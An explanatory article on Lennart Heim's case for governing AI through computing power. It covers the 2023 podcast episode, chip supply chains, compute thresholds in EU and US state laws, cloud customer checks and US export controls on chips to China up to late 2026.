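# Lennart Heim on compute governance: the 2023 Future of Life Institute Podcast episode

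## The episode and the argument for governing compute

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by observing or controlling who has access to computing power. In the field, "compute" means both that power and the specialised chips that supply it. On 6 April 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released a podcast episode on the subject. The host, Gus Docker, spoke for 50 minutes with Lennart Heim, a computer engineer who was then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The episode's page, Future of Life Institute's *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (2023), divides the conversation into ten chapters. After a brief introduction, they spend about three minutes on the risks of AI and eight on the reasons for focusing on compute. The longest chapter, at nine minutes,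 is about monitoring compute. Restricting access to chips takes six minutes, and subsidising access takes seven. Four shorter chapters fill the last sixteen minutes. They cover how far compute is a bottleneck for AI, the rivalry between the United States and China, the possible side effects of governing compute, and the comparison with nuclear energy.

The page has no transcript, so the account of Heim's views below draws on his papers and his transcribed interviews and talks. A companion episode of 30 March 2023, Future of Life Institute's *Lennart Heim on the AI Triad* (2023), covers the three inputs to an AI model (compute, data and algorithms), how factories make modern chips, and using hardware trends to forecast AI progress.

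Heim studied computer engineering in Zürich and Aachen and co-founded Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Heim (2025) recalled in *Day 2 Opening Remarks* that his interest in the subject began with a graph, when he looked up how much compute developers used to train AI systems and found it doubling every six months. He led the compute team at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, where he worked from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*. He is now an independent researcher in Washington, DC, and remains an adjunct fellow of GovAI.

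The clearest account of what Heim hoped to prevent is *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), a three-hour interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast published eleven weeks after the episode. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, sorted the dangers of AI into three kinds. The first is misalignment, in which an AI system ends up with goals that conflict with those of its makers or of humanity. The second is misuse, in which a system does what its operator wants and harms everyone else. The third, which Heim suggested calling "structural risks", is that AI could speed up science, labour and military competition so much that legislatures and other institutions could not keep pace.

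Wiblin supposed that Heim worked mainly on misuse, but Heim disagreed. He said that taking chips away from a reckless developer prevents misuse, but also keeps chips from someone who may take safety less seriously and so build a misaligned system. It also slows development in general. He called this a "really blunt tool". He was also thinking further ahead than the next model, and liked policies that a government could tighten gradually as AI systems became more capable.

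### What an AI chip does and who makes it

A computer trains a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, by repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers (its parameters) to improve its outputs. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. A single multiplication or addition of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP.

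A laptop's main processor handles almost any task but does few calculations at once. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for video games, does the same simple calculation many times in parallel, which suits neural networks very well. Chip designers have since added circuits specifically for this arithmetic, so Heim thinks "GPU" is no longer a fair name and prefers "AI accelerator" or "AI chip". Wiblin put the gain from specialisation at 10 to 100 times, and Heim replied that it is often bigger. These chips also need very fast links to one another because a large training run spreads one job over thousands of them.

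Wiblin also asked whether a developer could simply use many older, larger and slower chips. Heim answered that smaller transistors do more calculations per unit of energy, and energy is a big part of the cost. Chips that fill more space also need longer cables, which make fast links harder to build.

Chip production starts with design. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, though AMD competes with it and Google designs its own. Most designers own no factory and send their designs to a fabrication plant, or "fab". Heim estimated in 2023 that the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 percent of cutting-edge chips, with Samsung and Intel as the other important manufacturers. Fabs depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The smallest transistors require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Japanese firms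 spent billions trying to build them and failed.

After printing, TSMC or another contractor cuts and packages the chips, and the designer sells them. Most go to large data centres, whose owners, such as Amazon and Google, rent out computing power as a "cloud" service. Heim observed that leading AI developers either are cloud providers or partner with one.

### The argument, premise by premise

Heim's case for acting on AI through this supply chain comes down to four claims:

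1. More compute yields more capable models.
2. Chips are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms, so someone can withhold them, notice them and count them.
3. Few firms make them.
4. A government can therefore act on AI by acting on chips.

Scaling laws support the opening claim. In many areas of AI, a model's performance on its training task, such as predicting the next word of a text, improves predictably as training compute grows. Developers have bet heavily on this. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimated that the compute used to train notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. That is about 28 doublings, or one every five and a half months. Heim cited the six-month doubling again in May 2025, as the finding that had started his work rather than as a new measurement. Demand for chips has remained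 strong. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that TSMC and the main makers of the memory that AI chips need have far more orders than they can fill in 2026, and that some customers are offering double the regular price.

But scaling laws only predict how well a model will do at its training task, not which abilities will come with the better score. Heim qualified the claim with "all things being equal". Some striking abilities need little compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans after a training run of fewer than 10²³ operations, which Heim and colleagues put at about a hundredth of the compute behind models like GPT-4. So the claim is strong for the most capable general-purpose models but weak for specialised ones, including some that might be dangerous.

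In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a model reportedly trained on about 2,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI's chief executive was talking about 100,000. To many people this seemed to refute the argument for governing compute. Heim thought that those who declared compute unimportant had "freaked out in the wrong direction" over something fairly predictable. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given level of performance, but a company with fifty times the chips can use better algorithms too.

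The argument depends most on the fact that chips are physical objects. An algorithm is an idea written as code, and anyone who has the file can copy it with two keystrokes. Data takes up more space but is just as easy to copy, and there is no agreed way to measure it, since 700 gigabytes of Wikipedia and 700 gigabytes of forum posts are very different to train on. A chip can be in only one place, and while it runs one person's calculation it can't run another's.

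The number of chips a developer has also limits how much computation it can do. If it has N chips, each capable of s operations per second, a training run lasting t seconds can't exceed N × s × t operations. Ten thousand chips at 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for a hundred days, give at most about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The real total will be lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An outsider who knows the chip count can still dismiss any claim above the maximum. Large collections of chips are also hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling. In 2023 Heim guessed that fewer than ten data centres in the world could train a system like GPT-4.

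Stolen models are a hard case for compute governance. Training produces a file of parameters, which a thief can copy like any other data while the owner keeps the original. Nobody can count the copies or get them back. The same is true of an open-weight model, which its developer posts online for anyone to download. Controlling chips can't undo a theft or a release, because the compute-intensive training is already done. It still limits what the new holder can do next, because running a model for millions of users takes many chips, and so does training a better successor. In ChinaTalk's interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim and the historian Chris Miller discussed the growing amount of compute used to run models and whether espionage will make export controls obsolete.

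A shipped chip is easier to track than a file, but US restrictions have not kept all restricted chips out of China. In December 2026 the New York Times traced nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Still, reporters could count the servers and say where they went, which no one could do for 400 copies of a file, and each server can run in only one place at a time. Heim had anticipated the difficulty of controlling exported chips. He told Wiblin and Harris that he has "a way harder time" once a chip has left the country, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any moment. Physical control is therefore strong while a chip sits in a cooperative company's data centre, but much weaker after it is sold abroad.

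Heim distinguished the small number of chipmakers from inherent properties of chips, such as being countable. He called the small number a "state of affairs" that could change. He didn't expect it to change soon, partly because having the machines is not enough. ASML sends teams of engineers to keep its equipment running, and only a handful of people have the skill to do this.

Heim has been right so far by the most important measure. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, estimates that even if Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produced two million of them in 2026, they would equal only about 4 percent of Nvidia's total AI computing power. The analysis calls the assumptions behind that production figure very aggressive. With four million chips in 2027, the share would fall to 2 percent because Nvidia's output would grow faster. IFP estimates that roughly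 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

The bottleneck in lithography looks less secure than it did. In 2023 Heim said that firms without ASML's most advanced machines could not make cutting-edge chips. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) conclude that China's several hundred older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) in 2026. This is compatible with the 4 percent figure, since millions of weaker chips can still be a small fraction of Nvidia's total. But it means that China's shortfall is in the quantity and quality of its chips, and money and time can reduce it.

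Chip design is also opening up to new companies. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, describes how OpenAI used AI to help design its own chip, Jalapeño, in about half the usual time. I think this matters less for the argument than a new fab would, because a new designer still has to find someone able to manufacture the chip.

Wiblin worried that governing AI through chips would mean interfering with phones, laptops and every industry that uses a computer, because chips are everywhere. Heim replied that the relevant chips are the specialised ones in data centres, probably less than 1 percent of the total. Only a few governments matter, since the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan host most of the advanced supply chain. The US government had already used its position in October 2022 to restrict chip exports to China.

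The inference is sound, but it applies only to who can build and run large models. A government could know where every AI chip is without knowing whether the models running on them are safe. Heim readily conceded this, calling compute governance "not self-sufficient" and saying that other policies have to set the rules, which control over chips would help enforce.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

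Ten months after the podcast, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) developed the argument into a policy framework in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The report has nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI. In their summary, Heim and colleagues write that it is healthy to suspect a bias toward the interests of AI developers. The framework derives three capacities that a government could gain from the properties already described (compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain).

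Visibility means knowing who is developing and using AI that needs a lot of compute. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer rents, of what type and for how long, and how much internet traffic passes through them, without reading the customer's data. These records can help show whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, because serving a model to the public requires constant traffic, while training mostly uses data stored near the chips. Governments could build on such records by requiring providers to identify large customers, or by attaching legal duties to training runs above a set amount of compute.

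Allocation means shifting compute from some projects to others. A government might fund chips for university researchers, start-ups or poorer countries, or for work on clean energy and defences against the misuse of AI. It might also limit others' access. Heim and colleagues mention a bolder version in which a government or alliance of governments buys a large reserve of compute and uses it to adjust the supply available to the economy and thereby the pace of AI progress.

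Enforcement means responding to violations of the rules or making them technically difficult. The proposals for doing this require technology well beyond what exists. One is a chip that can form fast connections with only a small number of other chips, so that buyers could use it for ordinary work but could not link thousands together for a frontier training run. No such chip existed when the report came out. Another is a cryptographic "start switch" for the riskiest training runs that would work only if several parties consented, much as the locks on nuclear weapons prevent one person from arming them alone. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas differ widely in readiness, with some already being piloted by governments or companies and others still needing fundamental research.

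## Monitoring who trains large models

In 2023 nobody kept a list of who owned AI chips. Wiblin and Harris described the chips as readily available and untracked. A government that wanted to know about a large training run therefore mostly depended on what the developer chose to tell it. Visibility, as used in the framework above, could come from four sources.

Chip sales give the earliest warning that someone may be planning to train a large model. Few companies design AI chips, so their sales records show who is buying thousands of them, often well before a training run can start. But these records go out of date when a buyer resells the chips.

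A register of large owners would fix that, provided owners had to report transfers. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that he wanted "a registry of everybody who has more than 5,000 chips sitting somewhere", along with some knowledge of who was using them and perhaps for what. He thought the scheme could be voluntary at first.

The register would still mostly list data centre owners, while many developers rent computing power, so compute providers would have to report their largest customers. Finally, developers could report on themselves. Only they can readily say what a model is for and how they tested it, but a regulator with no other source would have to take their word for it.

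Heim was fairly optimistic about monitoring because he estimated that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. If governments agreed on a limit for training runs, they could express it as chips and time, something like "5,000 chips for six months", and look closely at anyone who wanted that much.

Heim said that before training, a government could license only the developer, because there is no model to test yet. He compared this to a driver's licence. After training, the government could test and license the model itself, and forbid providers to run unlicensed models. He added that if a model already in use turned out to be causing harm, police could call the provider and have the model switched off.

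### What chip-hours reveal

A compute provider bills by the chip and the hour, and it generally doesn't know what the customer is computing. Its business depends on this. Heim's example was Netflix, which rents Amazon's data centres even though Amazon runs a competing video service. What the provider does know is enough for an estimate, which adds utilisation to the earlier formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

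Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve. Nvidia's H100, its newest AI chip at the time of the podcast, peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on the arithmetic used in training. At 40 percent utilisation, it does about 4 × 10¹⁴. Five thousand H100s at that rate do 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days requires about 32,000 H100s.

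Heim's 5,000 chips running for six months would yield about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they were H100s, and about 10²⁵ if they were A100s, the previous generation. The lower figure is roughly the training compute of GPT-4. If a register counts chips rather than their speed, the same threshold therefore allows more compute with each new generation.

The estimate can also fall above or below a legal threshold, depending on the assumed utilisation. If a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation but 7.8 × 10²⁵ at 25 percent. The customer might also have trained ten small models, or used the chips only to answer users' questions. As Heim said, the bill gives only an upper bound. A regulator can still use it to rule out nearly all customers, because their chip-hours could not have reached the threshold.

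Nine months after the 80,000 Hours interview, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could probably develop ways to use the records described earlier to tell training from inference (running a finished model) and to measure the compute each job used. Providers could not learn what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" services will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this needs more research, as does recognising training runs that customers try to disguise.

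They want providers to protect models from theft, keep records of large-scale use, verify what customers report, and cut off those who break the rules. Governments already use private companies this way. Airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks must keep records that help expose money laundering.

The comparison is weaker where the provider and the customer are the same company, as with some leading developers. Heim and colleagues say such a firm should not escape the rules by calling its use of compute internal. That closes a loophole, but the regulator still has no independent party to report how the firm uses its compute.

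### The thresholds in law

Legislators mostly chose the last of the four sources, the developer's own report.

| Law | Training compute | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report to the federal government | Ended; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
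| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety information, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | As in California, but within 72 hours; large developers must also register | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The executive order came closest to Heim's scheme because it also covered hardware. It required reports on computing clusters that were linked by fast networks and capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s running at their peak, and a cluster of that size could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month. The cluster rule ended with the rest of the order.

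The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue in the same notice that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

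Developers can give notice before a large training run ends. They allocate compute in advance, as the EU guidelines quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* point out, so they can forecast whether they will cross the compute threshold. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may also cover models they never release.

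Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

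The California and New York laws share most of their wording. *California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ operations. Every developer above that threshold must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which are roughly risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. By default, these larger developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

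New York is creating a register of developers rather than chips. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and the state will publish a list of those who have filed. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Registration is already open, and the state's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

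The state laws are weak tools for monitoring training. The public report is due when the developer releases a model, which may be long after training. The law lists seven items that every developer above the threshold must report, such as the release date and supported languages, but training compute isn't among them. If a company files no report, the state can't tell whether the company stayed under 10²⁶ operations or ignored the law.

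*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that all the jurisdictions it compares rely on compute figures reported by developers, and that none has an independent technical means of checking those figures or finding undisclosed training runs. California's legislators seem aware of this problem. From 2027, a state department must review the definitions in California's law every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model falls under them.

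### Know-your-customer rules for the cloud

Provider records could supply that check. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, they would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity.

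Two months later, Heim and colleagues treated this as a first step. They wanted the government to extend the record-keeping to domestic customers who use compute at frontier scale, since an American developer can also build something dangerous. They also thought other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or developers would move to providers with looser checks on their customers.

Neither step followed in the United States. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still lists the rule as proposed, not enacted. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the rule rested on two executive orders. One of them was the order that Trump revoked.

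Export law has created a narrower duty. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) summarises a May 2025 policy statement under which an exporter may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if the exporter knows the company will use them to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* advises exporters to treat training on behalf of a customer based in China as a red flag that calls for more investigation. This gives companies a reason to ask what their customers are doing, but it doesn't give the government a record of who is training large models.

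### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP or any other specific amount of training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals for international agreements that include a figure, and the level above which they would ban training outright ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. One of them would regulate clusters of just 16 H100s, about three hundred times smaller than the holdings Heim wanted to register. In 2023, Heim said that 10²⁵ FLOP sounded dangerous to him because he had a mental picture of the model it would produce, but that it was "quite a stretch" to expect everyone to agree.

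A low-compute model can also be more dangerous than its FLOP count suggests. For example, it can give better answers if it uses more compute after training to work on each question for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing threshold laws and finds that none attaches any duty to inference.

Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model's training run may be far below the threshold even though the model has gained much of the large one's ability. The EU's guidelines partly address this by counting the compute used to train the original model as well as the compute used to distill it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). California's definition mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not distillation.

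Narrow models are the hardest case. A system trained only on biological data might be dangerous even with very little compute, as AlphaFold 2's small training run suggests. Lowering the compute threshold would not bring such a system under these rules, because California's and New York's laws cover only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and the EU's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models.

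The usual defence is that a threshold only selects which models to examine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds imperfect, since most risks rise gradually while a legal line is sharp, and describes a useful one as a compromise between what policymakers care about and what they can measure. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can know it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A compute threshold also exempts almost everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that very few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that they can manage one or two a year.

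This is a good answer to the complaint that harmless models will cross the compute threshold, since the result is an unnecessary examination of a company that can afford it. But it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines those. The EU's power to designate smaller models helps with general-purpose ones, provided somebody notices them. California's legislature acknowledged in its law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. A compute threshold is therefore a sensible way to choose which models to examine first, but models below it may need examining too.

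### Why Heim distrusts locks inside chips

If developers might lie and providers can't see enough, monitoring could be built into the chips. Wiblin raised the idea of chips that keep a tamper-proof record of their work for inspectors, or that shut down when they detect an unapproved training run. Heim saw the appeal, since a requirement on Nvidia or TSMC alone would cover most of the world's AI compute. Similar controls already exist in consumer products such as the iPhone, which runs only software that Apple approves.

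But Heim thought policymakers were too fond of hardware solutions, and he would tell them that computer security is terrible. His main example was a limit that Nvidia built into some gaming chips to slow their mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It worked for a while, but then Nvidia accidentally published software that disabled it, hackers stole the company's source code, and users eventually got around the limit.

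Nvidia's case was easy because the company knew exactly which calculation it wanted to slow down, whereas AI training varies from one model to the next and a developer could disguise it. The stakes were also low for Nvidia. If the United States sold powerful chips to a rival and relied on a built-in lock to restrict them, a single break could give the rival their full capability. Heim thought that "everything eventually gets broken" and that the only question is the cost, which a government might gladly pay.

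Heim was more hopeful about technology that lets a developer prove its claims, for example with cryptographic evidence that its largest training run was no bigger than it said. Yonadav Shavit outlined such a scheme in a 2023 paper. Proving that a training run took place is easier than proving that the data centre's remaining chips were not training something else, since they may also be serving users or running climate simulations. Heim called the latter an open research question.

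In the meantime he preferred to keep the chips in the data centres of trusted providers. Customers there never touch the hardware, and the provider can reset every machine when the rental ends.

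## Restricting and subsidising access to chips

A government that knows who wants large amounts of compute still has to decide who gets it. It can deny chips to some buyers, who must then smuggle them, make their own or do without. It can let them rent chips in someone else's data centre, where the provider can end the service. Or it can subsidise compute for people it wants to help, such as university researchers. The US has relied mainly on denying chips to China, and renting has been one of the main ways around this.

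### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that the United States needed both restrictions, because cutting off chip sales achieves little if China can build its own chips. The US government openly cited China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, as well as concerns about military uses and human rights abuses, such as the use of computer vision against the Uighurs. Heim added that many people misunderstood which chips the rule covered. It was about chips for data centres, whereas the processor in a tank or a rocket is closer to the one in a washing machine.

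It identified those chips by how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. The limit on data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded the limits. Commerce included the data exchange limit to spare ordinary products, because a limit on calculating speed alone would have caught gaming chips immediately and, Heim thought, a MacBook within five years. The government was worried about thousands of chips working together as a supercomputer, which requires fast connections.

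Nvidia responded by making versions for China with the same calculating speed but slower connections, at about 400 gigabytes per second. Heim estimated that this made training a cutting-edge system only 10 to 30 percent harder, which a developer who believed in AI would happily accept. He wanted the controls to make it perhaps ten times harder. In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the connection test with a limit on processing performance, which also covered the slowed versions.

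Heim expected well-designed controls to have little effect at first and much more later. If the best chips doubled in speed every year, a developer limited to the old ones would need sixteen of them to match one new chip after four years. Frontier developers are also building clusters with more chips each year, so the number of old chips needed to keep up grows even faster.

Heim was more confident about restricting equipment than about restricting chips, which he called "more debatable". He supported the chip controls on balance because they might dampen a race and leave fewer actors to worry about. But he thought it unfortunate that the United States had to use them and would have preferred treaties.

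### Chips for countries that follow the rules

Wiblin asked what would stop a developer from avoiding US rules by training its model abroad. Heim suggested sending chips only to countries that would enforce the same rules, probably US allies. Besides weakening a rival, export controls would then give governments that wanted chips a reason to regulate how their companies used them.

This works best before delivery, since an exporter can't take chips back from a country that stops enforcing the rules. So Heim preferred rental and wanted "safe havens of AI compute", data centres whose operators could cut off a dangerous customer. In the most extreme version, an international agency would manage a "compute bank" of data centres and decide who could use them.

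Renting chips has also helped Chinese companies get around export controls. The rules covered shipments of chips, so a company that could not import an Nvidia chip could use one in Malaysia over the internet. The provider could cut off its access at any time but had no reason to turn away a paying customer unless a government required it. So the advantage Heim sees in renting depends on someone having authority over the provider, and on the provider knowing who its customers are.

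### Paying for researchers' compute

Universities can't afford the training runs that large companies pay for. In the United States, the main proposal for helping them was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics, start-ups and small businesses access to compute. Heim discussed it with Schneider in *AI Compute 101*, a ChinaTalk interview. He argued that companies build AI systems to make money, whereas academics may be more interested in how the systems work. To study the most advanced systems, academics need compute.

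Schneider's solution was to give researchers credits for a commercial cloud. Heim partly agreed, but pointed out that running a job on thousands of chips has become a specialism. A team without the right engineers might use ten times as much compute as necessary and spend $10 million on a training run that should cost $1 million. He thought a public programme would have to provide engineering support as well as chips.

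Heim's main worry was that, if the subsidy worked, academics would build powerful models and many would want to publish the parameters. He had been "a huge fan of open source" all his life, but thought future models might be too easy to misuse. With Markus Anderljung, he urged NAIRR to consider "structured access", in which researchers send questions to a model over the internet but can't download it. He also thought that someone other than the researcher who trained a model should decide whether to release it.

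Britain faced the same choice in early 2023, when an official review recommended a public AI Research Resource. Heim co-signed a reply by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. It welcomed the investment but called the review a missed opportunity because the review made no practical recommendations about risky uses of compute. The signatories proposed tiered access, under which researchers who wanted more public compute would have to show they were using it responsibly or submit their systems to outside review. They also wanted companies to report very large training runs and compute providers to check their largest customers.

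Whittlestone and colleagues' last proposal was to give academics access to existing commercial models through the public resource. Public compute is partly meant to let independent researchers scrutinise frontier models, and they thought that access to the models might achieve this more directly than training new ones. Access is certainly cheaper, but a safety researcher who wants to know how training produced a dangerous behaviour needs to train models and look inside them, which a service that only returns answers doesn't allow.

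Several governments now provide compute. The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of NAIRR in January 2024, and the European Union offers researchers and start-ups time on its supercomputers through centres called AI Factories. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its parameters, code and training data.

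Britain's programme includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. At the utilisation assumed earlier, a team using the whole machine for two months could train a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so tiered access is a practical question for a public programme of this size. It would do little to constrain the leading companies, which don't need public compute and could ignore its conditions.

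### The diffusion rule and the H200

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the US policy closest to Heim's idea of sending chips only to countries that follow the rules. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing requirements for chips, and it added controls on the parameters of some models. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration promised a replacement but did not fully set one out, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

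The administration relaxed the controls for China itself. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began reviewing licence applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. It had previously presumed it would refuse them. The H200 is from Nvidia's Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its "total processing performance" (TPP) is below 21,000, according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026). TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

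The rule limits exports of each chip to half the number ever sold for use in the United States. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Egan and Sanders estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 1.7 million of them to US customers. The limit for the H200 would therefore be 850,000, and a comparable AMD chip brings the total to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. That is nearly as much compute as OpenAI had in use worldwide at the end of 2025. If the government approved every type of chip that qualifies, the limit would rise to 2.3 million.

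Exporters must also send the chips through a US laboratory for testing, which lets the government collect a 25 percent import tariff. They must certify that the sales won't delay American orders and that the Chinese military won't use the chips. IAPS thinks BIS has almost no leverage to enforce these promises once the chips are in China. The H200 has no kill switch, and a company that has just bought hundreds of thousands of chips may not care if BIS threatens to block further sales.

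China imported far fewer chips than the limit allowed because Beijing restricted them. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports and about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That is about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each, the price implied by IAPS's estimate of the tariff revenue. Nvidia announced in November that it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

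### Subsidiaries and rented chips

The controls on more advanced chips also had a gap. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that after the rule changes of May 2025, Chinese firms such as Alibaba could buy servers with Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in most countries outside China. Officials worried that such purchases had been legal. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that a sale needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that administration officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap.

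The guidance did not stop Chinese companies from renting. BIS addressed this in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

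This threshold is much lower than the 5,000 chips Heim suggested for a register. At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H200s would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A Chinese company could still rent just under the limit from several data centres, but it would have trouble combining those chips for one large training run. The rule is also the closest the United States has come to using rental to control access to chips, since a data centre abroad could now lose its supply if it serves the wrong customers.

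BIS also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks dealers in those countries are more likely to divert them. Companies based in the United States are exempt. BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule eighteen months after the government stopped enforcing it.

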